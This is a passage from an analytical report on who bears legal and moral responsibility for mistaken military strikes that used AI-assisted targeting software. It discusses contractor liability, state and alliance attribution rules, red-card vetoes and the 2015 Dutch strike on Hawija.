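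This division of duties is reasonable for the data. Palantir did not write the entry for the Minab compound and probably had no authority to change it. Its position is weaker on design, because the company influences whether users see the date of a source, whether the screen makes clear that nobody has checked it, and how much a person has to do before an attack. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of Palantir's software can be automated to the point where an operator approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. A company that offers this function can foresee that some users will approve targets too quickly, even if it cannot know which ones.

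The developer of a general-purpose model that runs inside such a product knows even less about individual attacks. Anthropic, whose Claude model ran within Maven, has said that it does not discuss with partners such as Palantir how Claude is used in specific operations, beyond routine technical matters, according to Fortune (2026). Such a developer can test the model's general reliability, publish its limits, and try to restrict its uses by contract. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about such restrictions. Invezz reports that the January strategy requires contracts to permit "any lawful use" and that Anthropic was blacklisted after refusing those terms. Under such terms, a supplier has less control over use and so a better argument that the user is responsible.

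### Obstacles to suing a supplier

A civil claim for damages requires no proof of a war crime, so it might seem the obvious route against a company. In the United States, the victims of a wartime strike face several obstacles:

- **The contract.** It is between the company and the government. Victims normally have no right to sue for a breach of it, and they may not even be able to read it.
- **The government contractor defence.** In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a drowned helicopter pilot, the Supreme Court protected suppliers from some claims over defective designs. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have met them, and the supplier must have disclosed any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.
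- **Combat immunity.** Federal law bars claims against the government that arise from combat in wartime, and courts have extended this protection to contractors.
- **Secrecy.** The government can refuse to release evidence that would endanger national security, and a court may then dismiss the case.

Families of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both because they arose from combat, so no court examined whether the system's design had contributed to the crew's mistake.

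The contractor defence may protect AI suppliers less well than helicopter makers, because developers update software often and a government that buys a finished commercial product may never have approved precise specifications for it. The defence's disclosure condition gives suppliers a reason to report known faults. But a claim over a wartime strike could still fail because of combat immunity.

The government is in a stronger position. It can write a required check into the contract, withhold payment or stop buying the product. If a company knowingly lied about what its software could do, the False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses. Any money recovered goes to the Treasury rather than the families, and these remedies only work if the government is willing to admit it bought a faulty product.

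### The moral crumple zone

When many people and a machine share control, the blame for an accident often falls on the person nearest to it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. In work on aviation that Bo cites, Elish found that responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

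The same tendency appeared after a road accident in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. There was some reason to blame the driver, who had been looking away from the road, but the company had designed a job in which one person had to watch a machine that seldom needed help.

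Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, made a similar argument after the Minab strike. He rejected Bloomberg's reporting on over-reliance on Maven and said that "the likely cause is human error", according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. Sankar also said that one person can now do in four hours what used to take 50 people two weeks. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that is a reduction from 4,000 hours of work to 4. It also means that one person can be blamed for work that 50 people used to share, and that fewer people are in a position to notice a mistake.

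"Human error" can still be a correct explanation. If commanders ignored warnings they had read, it would be right to blame them, however much software they used. Elish's concept applies to people who are blamed for harm they lacked the information, time or authority to prevent. It fits well for an analyst with seven minutes and a single source.

Some organisations have a reason to keep a person in this position. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase "human in the loop" often makes a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. They note that some European data-protection rights apply only to decisions "based solely on automated processing", so adding a person can remove a legal duty. Those rules concern civilian life, but the incentive may be similar in war, where officials regularly cite the human in the loop as the main safeguard.

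### How overseers see their own responsibility

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how software that limits people's choices affects their sense of responsibility. The 274 participants, recruited online, supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera. They then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system disabled the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from.

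The system always left the correct action available in the first nine rounds. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their own responsibility, the AI's and its developer's on a seven-point scale.

People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the other groups did. They also felt they had understood less and contributed less to causing it. Whether people had two, four or six actions made no significant difference. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups. According to the paper's abstract, neither did ratings of the AI's responsibility, but its results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

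The group with one option also chose faster and crashed less often in the first nine rounds, because the software had removed every wrong choice. Limiting people's choices improved safety while the software was right, but weakened their sense of responsibility. Participants in all groups rejected every action in only about 2 per cent of decisions.

A reviewer who can only accept or reject one recommended target seems to resemble the group with a single option. That group could not save the drone by rejecting everything, but a reviewer can save the people in the building by rejecting a wrong target. Faas and colleagues believe that a meaningful choice preserves a sense of responsibility, so reviewers with a real power to refuse may feel more responsible than that group did. The participants were also civilians with nothing at stake, and they rated themselves, so the study does not show whom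 a commander, a court or the public would blame.

If the result carries over to targeting, an organisation could name reviewers as the people responsible for a task in which they do not feel responsible. Faas and colleagues recommend telling overseers clearly where their responsibility ends, partly so that they do not become scapegoats. The researchers did not test whether people who feel less responsible also check less carefully.

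## How responsibility is divided between allied states and alliances

A state can be responsible for an attack even if none of its soldiers or officials is guilty of a crime. The claimant has to show that the conduct was the state's own and that it broke one of that state's international obligations. The claimant does not have to name the person at fault, or prove what that person intended, unless the rule at issue requires it. In law, "attribution" means treating conduct as the act of a particular state or organisation. In a joint operation, several states and an alliance may each have done part of what led to an attack, so a court has to decide attribution for each part.

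### Whose act it is

In 2001, the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, adopted the standard statement of these rules, a set of articles with commentary (International Law Commission, 2007). The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of the rules discussed here as customary law.

The conduct of any state organ is the conduct of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank. An organ is any person or body that makes up the state's organisation, so the rule covers a junior image analyst as well as a defence minister. Additional Protocol I applies the same rule to war, making a party to a conflict "responsible for all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". The state is responsible even if its people disobeyed orders. The International Law Commission cites the case of two Mexican officers who took a French national named Caire to their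 barracks and shot him after failing to extort money from him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means that it had given them.

These rules have no separate category for software. An officer's reliance on a program's ranking is the officer's own conduct, and therefore the state's. The conduct of the company that wrote the program counts as the state's only if the law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority, or if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A company that only sells and maintains a product probably meets neither condition, but the state is still responsible for what its officers do with the product.

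States sometimes lend each other officials or units. The borrowing state becomes responsible for their conduct only if they act under its authority, for its purposes and under its exclusive direction and control. In the Chevreau case, the arbitrator held that Britain was not responsible for the negligence of a British consul who lost papers while temporarily running the French consulate in Persia. Military cooperation seldom meets these conditions. Troops sent to help defend another country remain their own state's responsibility as long as they stay under its authority, and the presence of a national officer with a red card, the power to veto their tasks, is good evidence that they do. If a unit acts on the joint instructions of two states, its conduct is the act of both.

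### Three rulings on troops under international command

In 2011 the International Law Commission adopted articles on the responsibility of international organisations, parallel to its articles on states. An organisation is responsible for the conduct of its officials and of anyone else who carries out its functions, which would include the staff of a NATO headquarters when they act for the alliance. Responsibility for troops is harder to assign, because the state that contributes them usually keeps some authority over them, such as discipline and criminal jurisdiction. The organisation is responsible for the troops' conduct if it had effective control over that particular conduct.

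The test is who actually controlled events, which may differ from the formal chain of command. After attacks on the UN force in Somalia in the 1990s, a UN inquiry found that several national contingents kept asking their own governments for orders before carrying out the force commander's. It would be difficult to attribute those contingents' actions to the UN.

Courts have disagreed about how to apply the test. The best-known rulings show how a court might treat a strike by one ally under another's command, although they did not involve AI or target selection.

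The most criticised ruling is the European Court of Human Rights' *Decision as to the Admissibility of Application no. 71412/01* (2007), usually called Behrami. In March 2000, boys in Kosovo found cluster bomblets left from NATO's bombing the year before. One exploded, killing Gadaf Behrami and badly injuring his brother Bekir. Their father argued that French troops in the NATO-led force, KFOR, should have marked or cleared the site. In a joined case, Ruzhdi Saramati complained that KFOR had detained him unlawfully. KFOR's brigades had national commanders and followed national rules of engagement, while KFOR kept operational command, according to a legal journal's introduction to *Behrami and Behrami v. France and Saramati v. France, Germany & Norway* (2007).

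The court treated the conduct as the UN's because the UN Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" and had delegated only operational command. The UN is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the court could not hear the complaints.

Milanović and Papić, in *As Bad as It Gets* (2009), consider this analysis "entirely at odds with the established rules of responsibility" and doubtful as policy. The criticism is justified, because the members of the Security Council had no part in deciding whether a patch of ground in Kosovo needed warning signs. Under the same reasoning, a state that bombed the wrong building in a campaign authorised by the Security Council could say that the UN had done it. According to *What's Wrong with Behrami and Saramati?*, British courts still took the same approach in the Serdar Mohammed case and in Kontic, which came nearly ten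 years after Behrami.

The European court reached a different result in Al-Jedda v. United Kingdom in 2011. American soldiers had arrested Hilal Al-Jedda in Iraq, apparently on information from British intelligence, and British forces then held him without charge for more than three years. Britain argued that its troops were part of a multinational force authorised by the Security Council, according to the judgment extracts in ICRC's *ECHR Grand Chamber*, and so were exercising international authority rather than Britain's own. The court applied the effective control test and took into account that the Security Council's resolution had left the force's command structure unchanged, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *European Court of Human Rights, Al-Jedda vs United Kingdom*. It found that the Security Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority and control over the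 troops. Only British forces controlled the detention centre, so the detention was Britain's act. The court did not overrule Behrami, and a government can still argue that its operation resembles the one in Kosovo.

The court did not hold a state and an organisation responsible together in either case. The Dutch courts accepted that this was possible in a case about Srebrenica, the Bosnian enclave where Bosnian Serb forces killed up to 8,000 Muslims in July 1995. Three men had taken refuge in the compound of Dutchbat, the Dutch battalion in the UN peacekeeping force. On 13 July the battalion sent them away instead of evacuating them, and Bosnian Serb forces or allied paramilitaries murdered them, as Opinio Juris' *Supreme Court Decision Rendered in Dutchbat Case* (2013) recounts. Two of the men were the father and brother of Hasan Nuhanović, a UN interpreter, who sued the Dutch state together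 with the family of the third, Rizo Mustafić.

A district court rejected the claims in 2008 because the Netherlands had transferred operational command of Dutchbat to the UN. The appeal court reversed this in 2011, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal in 2013. According to the International Crimes Database's *The State of the Netherlands v. Hasan Nuhanović*, the Supreme Court held that the Netherlands and the UN could both have effective control over the same conduct, and that a finding against one did not determine whether the other was responsible. The government had also asked the courts to show restraint in reviewing its troops' conduct. In its press release, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2013) called this unacceptable because it would leave the courts almost nothing to review, but said judges must allow for decisions made under great pressure in war.

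The appeal court's reasoning matters most for targeting. Nollkaemper's *Dual Attribution* explains that the court considered whether the state was able to control its troops, as well as what happened in the particular case. A state with a red card holder in the headquarters has that ability, even if an alliance commander of another nationality gives the orders. On this reasoning, the attack could be the act of both the state and the alliance.

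Nuhanović is a limited precedent for a normal NATO air campaign, in which a capital may intervene much less. In that case, the enclave had fallen, the mission there was ending, and the Dutch government was directly involved in decisions about the evacuation. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) returned to the effects of transferring command in a case brought by the Mothers of Srebrenica, a group of survivors. It limited Dutch liability to 10 per cent of the losses of relatives of about 350 men whom Dutchbat had sent away from its compound, because it estimated that the men would have had a 10 per cent chance of survival if they had stayed.

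### When several states are responsible for one wrong

If several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state can hold each of them to account. None of them can reduce its responsibility on the grounds that others are also responsible. The injured state cannot recover more than its loss, and a state that has paid may seek a contribution from the rest. The rule also covers states that carry out an operation jointly or act through a common body, and a multinational targeting staff could be such a body.

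The rule does not settle how much each state must pay. Many national legal systems have "joint and several" liability, which lets a victim collect the whole sum from any one wrongdoer. The International Law Commission warns against assuming that international law works the same way. The Pacific island state of Nauru sued Australia alone in the International Court of Justice over the administration of the island, which Australia had run on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand. The court allowed the claim to proceed but left open whether Australia would owe all of the damages. Australia then settled for a sum equal to Nauru's full claim, and the other two governments agreed to contribute.

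States can also cause the same harm through separate wrongs. In 1946, British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. Yugoslavia had apparently laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because Albania knew or should have known about them and did not warn the ships. The other state's role did not reduce Albania's responsibility.

In the Corfu Channel case, Albania had a duty to warn of mines because they were in its own waters. That reason does not apply to an ally that withholds a warning about a bad target record, and the law of targeting has no express rule that a state must tell its allies about such an error. The nearest rule is the duty in Additional Protocol I to take constant care to spare civilians "in the conduct of military operations". This wording is broader than the duty to verify targets, which falls on those who plan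 or decide on an attack. It is unsettled whether the duty of constant care applies to an intelligence service that compiles a record for another country's aircraft.

### Helping another state's wrongful act

A state that supplies intelligence could also be responsible for aiding or assisting a wrongful act. Under Article 16 of the Commission's 2001 articles, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and if the act would also have been wrongful had it acted itself. The commentary adds that the state must intend its help to facilitate the wrongful act. The help need not be essential, but it must contribute significantly to the act. Providing the location of a target would easily qualify.

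A state that assists in an attack is responsible only for its own assistance. If its contribution was minor, it does not have to compensate the victim for the whole injury. But if the attack could not have happened without its help, the whole injury may be attributable to both states.

Disputes over help between allies usually concern bases and intelligence. In 1986 Britain let American aircraft use its airfields to bomb Libya. Libya held Britain partly responsible, but Britain replied that the raid was lawful self-defence, so it had not assisted a wrongful act. More recently, the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Article 16 Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* has applied the rule against assisting wrongful acts to European states whose help the American drone programme relies on heavily. In such cases, the helping state usually has at least a general idea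 of what its ally is doing.

Article 16 is much harder to apply when nobody noticed the error in an identification. An attack based on a reasonable mistake may be lawful, in which case there was no wrongful act to assist. If the attacking state was careless, the attack was wrongful, but Article 16 covers the supplier only if it knew the circumstances that made the attack wrongful. A supplier that also believed the building was a barracks did not know them, so Article 16 is less likely to apply when allies share the mistake.

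It also matters who in the supplying state knew. All of a state's organs count as one for attribution, but for aid or assistance the commentary requires the organ or agency that gives the help to be aware of the circumstances. If an analyst in one agency knows about a clinic and another agency sends out the old record, the supplying state can argue that the sending agency did not know. As at Minab, an unconnected database could keep information from the people making the decision.

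Even a supplier that knows its information will be used in an unlawful strike may avoid responsibility if a court follows the commentary to Article 16, which requires intent. Governments hardly ever share target records intending to help with an unlawful attack. Article 16 itself mentions only knowledge, and lawyers disagree about whether the commentary can add to it. In a 2016 paper for Chatham House, Harriet Moynihan argued that wilful blindness may count as knowledge if a state deliberately avoids learning the truth despite credible evidence. That would cover a ministry that refused to open a report about a doubtful target, but not one that had only failed to update its files.

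### The duty to ensure respect

Article 1 of each of the four Geneva Conventions obliges states to "respect and to ensure respect" for the convention in all circumstances. Every government accepts that it must make its own forces obey the convention, but there is dispute over how far it must also influence others.

The ICRC takes the broadest view of allied states' responsibility in its 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention. It argues that states must not encourage or assist violations by others, and must do what they reasonably can to prevent and end them. How much a state must do depends on its influence and knowledge, so an ally in the same headquarters must do more than a distant country. The ICRC also says that a state must opt out of any coalition operation that it expects to violate the conventions. It does not require the intent that the commentary on Article 16 requires.

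In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States must not encourage the Contra rebels in Nicaragua to violate humanitarian law. In 2004 it wrote that every party to the Geneva Conventions must ensure respect for them, whether or not it is a party to the conflict. The court has said less about what a state must actively do. The United States rejects a general legal duty to make other countries comply. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that the US promotes compliance by its partners as a matter of policy. Some scholars agree with the United States that the drafters in 1949 mainly meant the duty to cover each state's own forces and population.

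If the ICRC is right, the duty could apply to a supplier that has good reason to doubt a record but cannot be sure it is wrong. Article 16 probably does not apply in that case. A court could ask whether the supplier had a reasonable way to update its records and tell its allies about corrections. But the duty requires only reasonable effort, so a state that maintained its records well and still missed a change would not have broken it. Because the United States disputes the duty, its allies cannot count on that protection in operations that rely on American intelligence.

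### One attack, three states and an alliance

A hypothetical case shows how the rules apply together. State A's intelligence service supplies a record that describes a compound as a barracks. The record is four years old, and the barracks has since become a clinic. Alliance staff run a shared platform that ranks the compound as a threat. An officer from State B, serving in the alliance's headquarters, approves it as a target. An aircraft from State C bombs it and kills twelve patients and nurses.

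Nobody in the states or the alliance knew about the clinic, but B's officer and C's planners each had time to order a new satellite image, which would have shown ambulances in the yard. Neither did, so both failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. If no feasible check would have revealed the clinic, the attack might be lawful, and perhaps nobody would be responsible under any of these rules.

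| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| A state answers for its own organs | C answers for the attack. A answers for the record if supplying it broke a duty. B answers for the approval if its officer was still acting for B |
| A complete loan moves responsibility | No change. C kept a red card, so its aircraft was not under B's exclusive control |
| An organisation answers for conduct under its effective control | The alliance answers for the approval if the officer was acting for it. It may also answer for the attack, together with C |
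| Several states can answer for one wrong | A victim's state could hold C responsible for the whole attack, and B too if the two acted jointly |
| Aid or assistance | A is not responsible, because it did not know about the clinic |
| Duty to ensure respect | A is probably not responsible, unless its system for updating records was plainly inadequate |

If the officer took orders only from the alliance, the approval was the alliance's act. If B gave instructions or could have overruled the officer on this target, a court could treat the approval as B's act too. If the Security Council had authorised the campaign, C could argue under Behrami that even the bombing was the UN's act.

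**A had been warned.** Suppose a doctors' organisation told A's intelligence service about the clinic a year before the attack, and the service sent out the old record anyway. A then knew the fact that made the attack wrongful. A would be responsible for aid or assistance if the court required only knowledge, but might not be if it also required intent. It would be easier to argue that A broke its own duties to take constant care or to ensure respect. If the warning had reached only A's embassy, the claim for aid or assistance would be much weaker.

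C's position has not changed, because a warning to A does not show what C knew. C still failed to order the new image.

**B hid the source.** Suppose A had received no warning, but B's officer could see that the entry rested on a single four-year-old record. To protect the source, the officer removed the date and marked the entry "recently verified". This weakens B's case and strengthens C's. The officer helped decide on the attack and had reason to doubt the target, so B, the alliance or both committed a breach when the officer failed to check it. B could not defend itself by showing that the officer broke its rules on labelling intelligence.

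C, however, could argue that the false label had made another image seem unnecessary. If a court agreed, C's attack might not be wrongful. B could not then be responsible for assisting C, because there would be no wrongful act to assist, but it would still be responsible for its own failure to verify.

**C could not inspect the source.** In the last variation, the label correctly marks the source as secret, and A refuses to tell C how old the record is. C cannot examine the intelligence, but it knows that something is missing, unlike in the case of the false label. It can send a drone, order a satellite image, ask A to confirm the date without revealing the source, or use its red card. If none of these is possible in time and real doubt remains about whether the compound is military, C must not attack it. An ally's secrecy limits which checks are feasible, but C still may not bomb a place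 it has not adequately verified.

A may also be responsible in this variation if it knew the record was old and used secrecy to avoid saying so, because protecting a source seldom requires withholding the record's date.

### Should the attacker or the supplier bear the responsibility?

There are good reasons to leave the main responsibility with the state whose forces attack. Investigators can usually find out whose aircraft dropped a bomb, but the origins of a target record may remain secret for decades. The attacker is also the last participant able to prevent the harm, and it would have less reason to check what it received if it could pass responsibility back to the supplier. Suppliers facing that responsibility might also share less intelligence, including intelligence that shows where civilians are.

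Practice tends in the same direction. In 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA, without using AI, had identified the building as a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because databases gave an old address for the embassy. The United States, rather than NATO, paid China for the damage and the victims. But the US had both identified the target and bombed it, so the case does not show what allies would do if one misidentified a target and another bombed it. The Dutch strike on Hawija in Iraq, which also involved no reported AI, is closer to that situation because the Netherlands relied on targeting work by the American-led coalition.

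The argument for holding the attacker responsible is weaker if it cannot realistically find the mistake. Economists who study accidents often favour placing liability on whoever can prevent them most cheaply. In a hypothetical example, a wrong strike costs the responsible states €10 million and 1 per cent of records are wrong, so the expected cost per record is €100,000. The supplier can check a record for €10,000 and catches 90 per cent of errors. The attacker, which cannot see the sources, spends €50,000 per record and catches 40 per cent.

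If only the attacker pays for mistakes, it has no financial reason to check, because a check costs it €50,000 and saves it an expected €40,000. The supplier has no financial reason to check either. If the two split the bill equally, the supplier's check costs it €10,000 and saves it €45,000, so it will check. But if ten allies split the bill equally, the check saves the supplier only €9,000, and it again has no financial reason to check. Sharing responsibility can make an alliance more or less careful, depending on how much of the bill falls on those who can prevent the error.

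The attacking state might solve the problem by refusing records that the supplier has not checked. A large military power can do this, but a small ally that depends on American satellites has less bargaining power and may face pressure to take part. Money is also a poor measure, because the duty to verify remains even when checking is expensive, and governments may worry more about scandal than about damages.

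It would be better to keep the attacker fully responsible for its attack and give the supplier duties it can carry out. The supplier should state when someone last checked a record, pass on any known doubts and warn every recipient if it finds an error. If it breaks one of these duties, it should answer to the victims for that failure and repay the attacker part of what the attacker has paid. The attacker alone would be responsible for an honest mistake in a properly dated record. This would leave some incentive to share intelligence and avoid dividing responsibility among every member that once added something to the database.

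The alliance needs duties of its own because the state that supplies the information and the state that carries out the attack may both lack control over the shared platform. If the platform drops a date from a record or ranks old entries as if they were new, the organisation that configured it is in the best position to fix the fault. If only member states were held responsible, that organisation's staff would have little reason to fix it.

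### What NATO has disclosed about liability

NATO has not published liability terms for its version of the Maven Smart System. No public document sets out whether a member that supplies an incorrect record must reimburse another that acts on it, whether the alliance accepts claims over the platform's output, or what Palantir owes NATO if the software fails. NATO officers have described who owns the data and who controls the updates, but neither arrangement determines who is responsible for a mistaken strike.

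NATO members have agreed how to divide compensation for damage from other activities. Under their 1951 agreement on the status of forces, if one member's troops cause damage on duty in another member's territory, the host normally pays 25 per cent of a third party's claim and the sending state pays 75 per cent. If several members' forces may have caused the damage and nobody can establish which did, those members divide the cost equally, but a host whose forces were not involved pays half as much as each of the others. These rules would not cover a strike in a country outside the alliance, and they exclude war damage in hostilities under the North Atlantic Treaty.

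The UN's standard agreement with countries that contribute peacekeepers is a closer model for a shared targeting system. The UN accepts liability to outsiders and can recover the money from the contributing state if its personnel acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct. NATO could similarly pay a claim and then recover the money from a member that had ignored a warning about its own record.

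Members may already have made such an agreement in a classified document. It would bind only its parties and could not remove any claim that victims have against a state under the general rules. But a bereaved family could not find out from a secret agreement where to send a claim, and a small state deciding whether its pilots should accept a target from the platform may need to know beforehand who will pay if the record is wrong.

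## Who inside the operation can question an identification before an attack

A small state that does not know who would be liable for a wrong strike can still use its red card holder to keep its own aircraft out of the strike. Analysts, vetting staff, lawyers, commanders and pilots can also object before the attack, when an objection may cause no more than a delay. Their influence depends on the four conditions for a workable challenge, which the table applies to each position. These positions are typical but vary between operations.

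| Person | Knows of the target | Sees the grounds | Standing | Reaches a decider | Effect of an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Not always | Own source, seldom the rest | To correct own work | Through supervisors | A correction, or a search for more intelligence |
| Vetting staff | Yes | Most of the file | Yes, it is their task | Yes | The file goes back, or the target comes off the list |
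| Legal adviser | If consulted | The file as staff present it | To advise | Yes, the commander | Delay or new conditions; the commander may overrule it |
| Red card holder | When the coalition offers the target | What allies release | To refuse for one state | Yes | That state stays out |
| Approving commander | Yes | A summary, and more on request | Full | Is the decider | The attack stops or waits |
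| Pilot or operator | Shortly before the attack | The target package and own sensors | To abort | Yes, by acting | No attack for now; the target usually stays on the list |

### Analysts, vetting staff, lawyers, commanders and pilots

An analyst may know a source better than anyone else but never learn that it is being used to identify a target. The analyst who recorded the changes at the Minab school in 2019 may have been in that position. Even when an analyst is watching the target live, their warning may not reach the person who decides whether to attack. In February 2010, in a case with no reported use of AI, American helicopters attacked a convoy in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province and killed as many as 23 civilians. Image analysts in Florida had reported children in the vehicles, but the US military's investigation found that the drone crew played down such reports, so the commander on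 the ground was not fully informed.

Vetting staff are in a stronger position because their job is to question the intelligence. They can stop a file by rejecting it. If they approve it with a reservation, the reservation helps only if it stays attached to the file and somebody later reads it.

Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. An adviser checks whether an attack would be lawful but normally has to rely on the intelligence file for the facts. The adviser may therefore do more good by asking how old an image is, or whether anybody sleeps at a workplace, than by giving a legal opinion. The commander can overrule the adviser. Advisers also need some job security. In February 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to replace the most senior military lawyers and said he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks to the president's orders.

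The approving commander can stop an attack for every unit under their command and order another satellite image or a second check. But commanders mostly read summaries and depend on others to tell them when something is doubtful.

A pilot's options depend on the mission, according to the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), an official Dutch inquiry usually called the Sorgdrager Commission. When pilots support troops on the ground, they fly within a few kilometres of the target and can examine its surroundings. On 17 October 2014, two unidentified vehicles appeared near a target in Iraq after a Dutch pilot had released a bomb, and the pilot steered it to empty ground. In planned attacks on fixed sites, pilots often release their weapons from much farther away. They can see the building but not whether people are near it, and they cannot divert a GPS-guided bomb after release.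 Dutch pilots could not assess the intelligence themselves on either kind of mission.

### What a red card can stop

According to the Dutch Defensiestaf's account of the air campaign against ISIS in Iraq and Syria, a coordination board at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar met three times a week and offered targets to the partner states. Each state's red card holder checked whether the task met the nation's conditions for taking part, its rules of engagement and its obligations under humanitarian law. If something was unclear, the holder could question the staff who had developed the target, which could lead to more intelligence gathering. The Dutch holder answered to the Dutch chief of defence, not to the coalition's commander, and did not supervise the operation.

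A red card therefore keeps one state's forces out of an attack but leaves the target on the list, where the coalition can offer it to another state. This makes the red card a much weaker protection against wrong identifications. Suppose five states examine the same wrong target, and each independently has an even chance of noticing the error. An attack would follow about 3 per cent of the time if a single refusal removed the target from the list, but about 97 per cent of the time if the coalition offered it to one state after another until one accepted.

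Giving every state a veto over the whole coalition would let states block attacks for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as domestic politics or a narrower mandate. A better rule would be to require a state that refuses a target to pass on its reason. The next state should then look again at the target if the first refused because it thought people lived in the building, whereas a refusal because of a parliamentary restriction is not evidence about the building.

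The Sorgdrager Commission found no record of a Dutch officer playing a red card during an attack. The Dutch refused targets earlier, when the coalition informally asked whether they would accept them, so a count of formal red cards would miss these refusals. In one case, a Dutch red card holder consulted The Hague and declined to attack a chlorine plant because the estimate predicted civilian casualties. In May 2015, the Dutch declined another target after additional drone video showed civilians nearby.

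Some of the arrangements weakened the check. It was formally the job of the commander of the Dutch F-16 detachment in Jordan, who was also responsible for flying the missions. *Vragen van het lid Jasper van Dijk (SP) aan de Minister van* (van Dijk and Ollongren, 2023), an exchange of parliamentary questions and answers, followed a newspaper report that the commander had been checking himself. In practice, the commander delegated the decision to an officer in Qatar. That officer could accept a target alone if the collateral damage estimate predicted no civilian casualties, but otherwise had to refuse or consult superiors. If the estimate wrongly predicted none, the officer could therefore accept a risky target without consulting superiors.

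The Dutch could not check the estimate either. An addendum to the report of the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) describes an October 2014 email in which a Dutch officer in Qatar remarked that he had to take the calculations entirely on trust because he was not allowed to see them.

### The decision to bomb Hawija

On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an ISIS car-bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. No use of AI was reported. The Sorgdrager Commission found that at least 70 civilians died, while *Committee Sorgdrager*, published by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives a figure of at least 85. The coalition had correctly identified the site as a bomb factory, but the intelligence services had missed the large quantity of explosives stored there. The bombs set off these explosives, and the blast reached far beyond the target into a residential area.

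The coalition had located the site in December 2014. An American targeting team in Virginia classified it as a car-bomb factory from four reports. Between December and April, only three of 13 image scans showed activity there. The coalition's procedure required all the American intelligence agencies to agree to the target. The CIA agreed, citing four human sources, but noted "the potential for collateral damage based on the adjacent residential neighbourhood". The commission could not establish how much weight anyone gave to this remark.

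The first plan used five 500-pound bombs, and planners apparently estimated that it would cause civilian casualties. The coalition allowed none at the time, so planners switched to one 500-pound bomb and five smaller precision bombs. They then estimated no casualties at night and one by day, the site's guard. Only the United States and the Netherlands had the smaller bombs, and the Americans were probably using theirs in Syria, so the target went to the Dutch.

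Dutch officers had a few days in which to object:

- On 28 May a working group discussed the target. The three Dutch officers who might have attended each remember that it was one of the others.
- On 29 May, at three in the afternoon, the coordination board approved the target. Its papers listed no legal or political concerns and mentioned only the neighbouring warehouses as a collateral concern.
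- Three hours later an American board in Kuwait, which the Dutch officers did not know existed, put the target before the coalition's commander. Lieutenant General Terry approved it and wanted the attack "at the earliest possible time".
- On 31 May the Dutch received the formal request.

The two red card holders in Qatar refused to accept an early version of the plan that set the attack for nine in the evening, when people would be outdoors to escape the heat. The American planner resisted at first, partly because a later attack meant rescheduling a tanker aircraft, but then agreed to two minutes before midnight. The commission considered the change a careful extra precaution.

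The objection was based on the belief that people passed through the area but did not live there. One holder remembered an industrial site with no housing within a few hundred metres. The other thought of worshippers walking home from a mosque. In fact, people lived and worked in the industrial zone, displaced families had taken shelter there, and three residential districts formed a half circle around the site. A later hour protected people in the street but not those asleep nearby. The commission concluded that both the Dutch and the American military should have known that people lived there.

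The Dutch also knew that the official estimate might be too low. Treffers (2020) reports in *Airwars learns that another Coalition ally had refused to conduct deadly Hawijah* that, according to the defence ministry's own investigation, earlier attacks on similar sites had pointed to greater damage. Planners expected this damage to stay within the industrial complex and, at night, to affect only property, so the red card holder judged it not excessive. Treffers also cites a senior officer from another country who said that at least one other ally had refused the target. It is not known whether the Dutch officers heard of this refusal or the reasons for it.

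The pilots had even less information. Their commander relied on the Americans' judgement that the target was good enough. The lead pilot said the briefing had not covered the neighbouring residential districts and called the mission fairly standard. The two aircraft released their bombs 8 to 16 kilometres from the factory.

The Dutch red card holders thus met three of the four conditions. They knew about the target, had the right to refuse it and could reach people able to change the plan, as the new strike time shows. But they could not see the grounds for the identification. According to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike and Lays Out Further*, they lacked Dutch intelligence on the target, the ability to verify American information and a Dutch lawyer with them.

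The lawyer was in Jordan because the operations centre restricted access for countries outside the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The coalition had partly lifted this restriction for lawyers in February 2015. The Dutch learned of the change in the spring, decided in May to move their lawyer to Qatar and had a lawyer there by the end of June, a few weeks after the attack.

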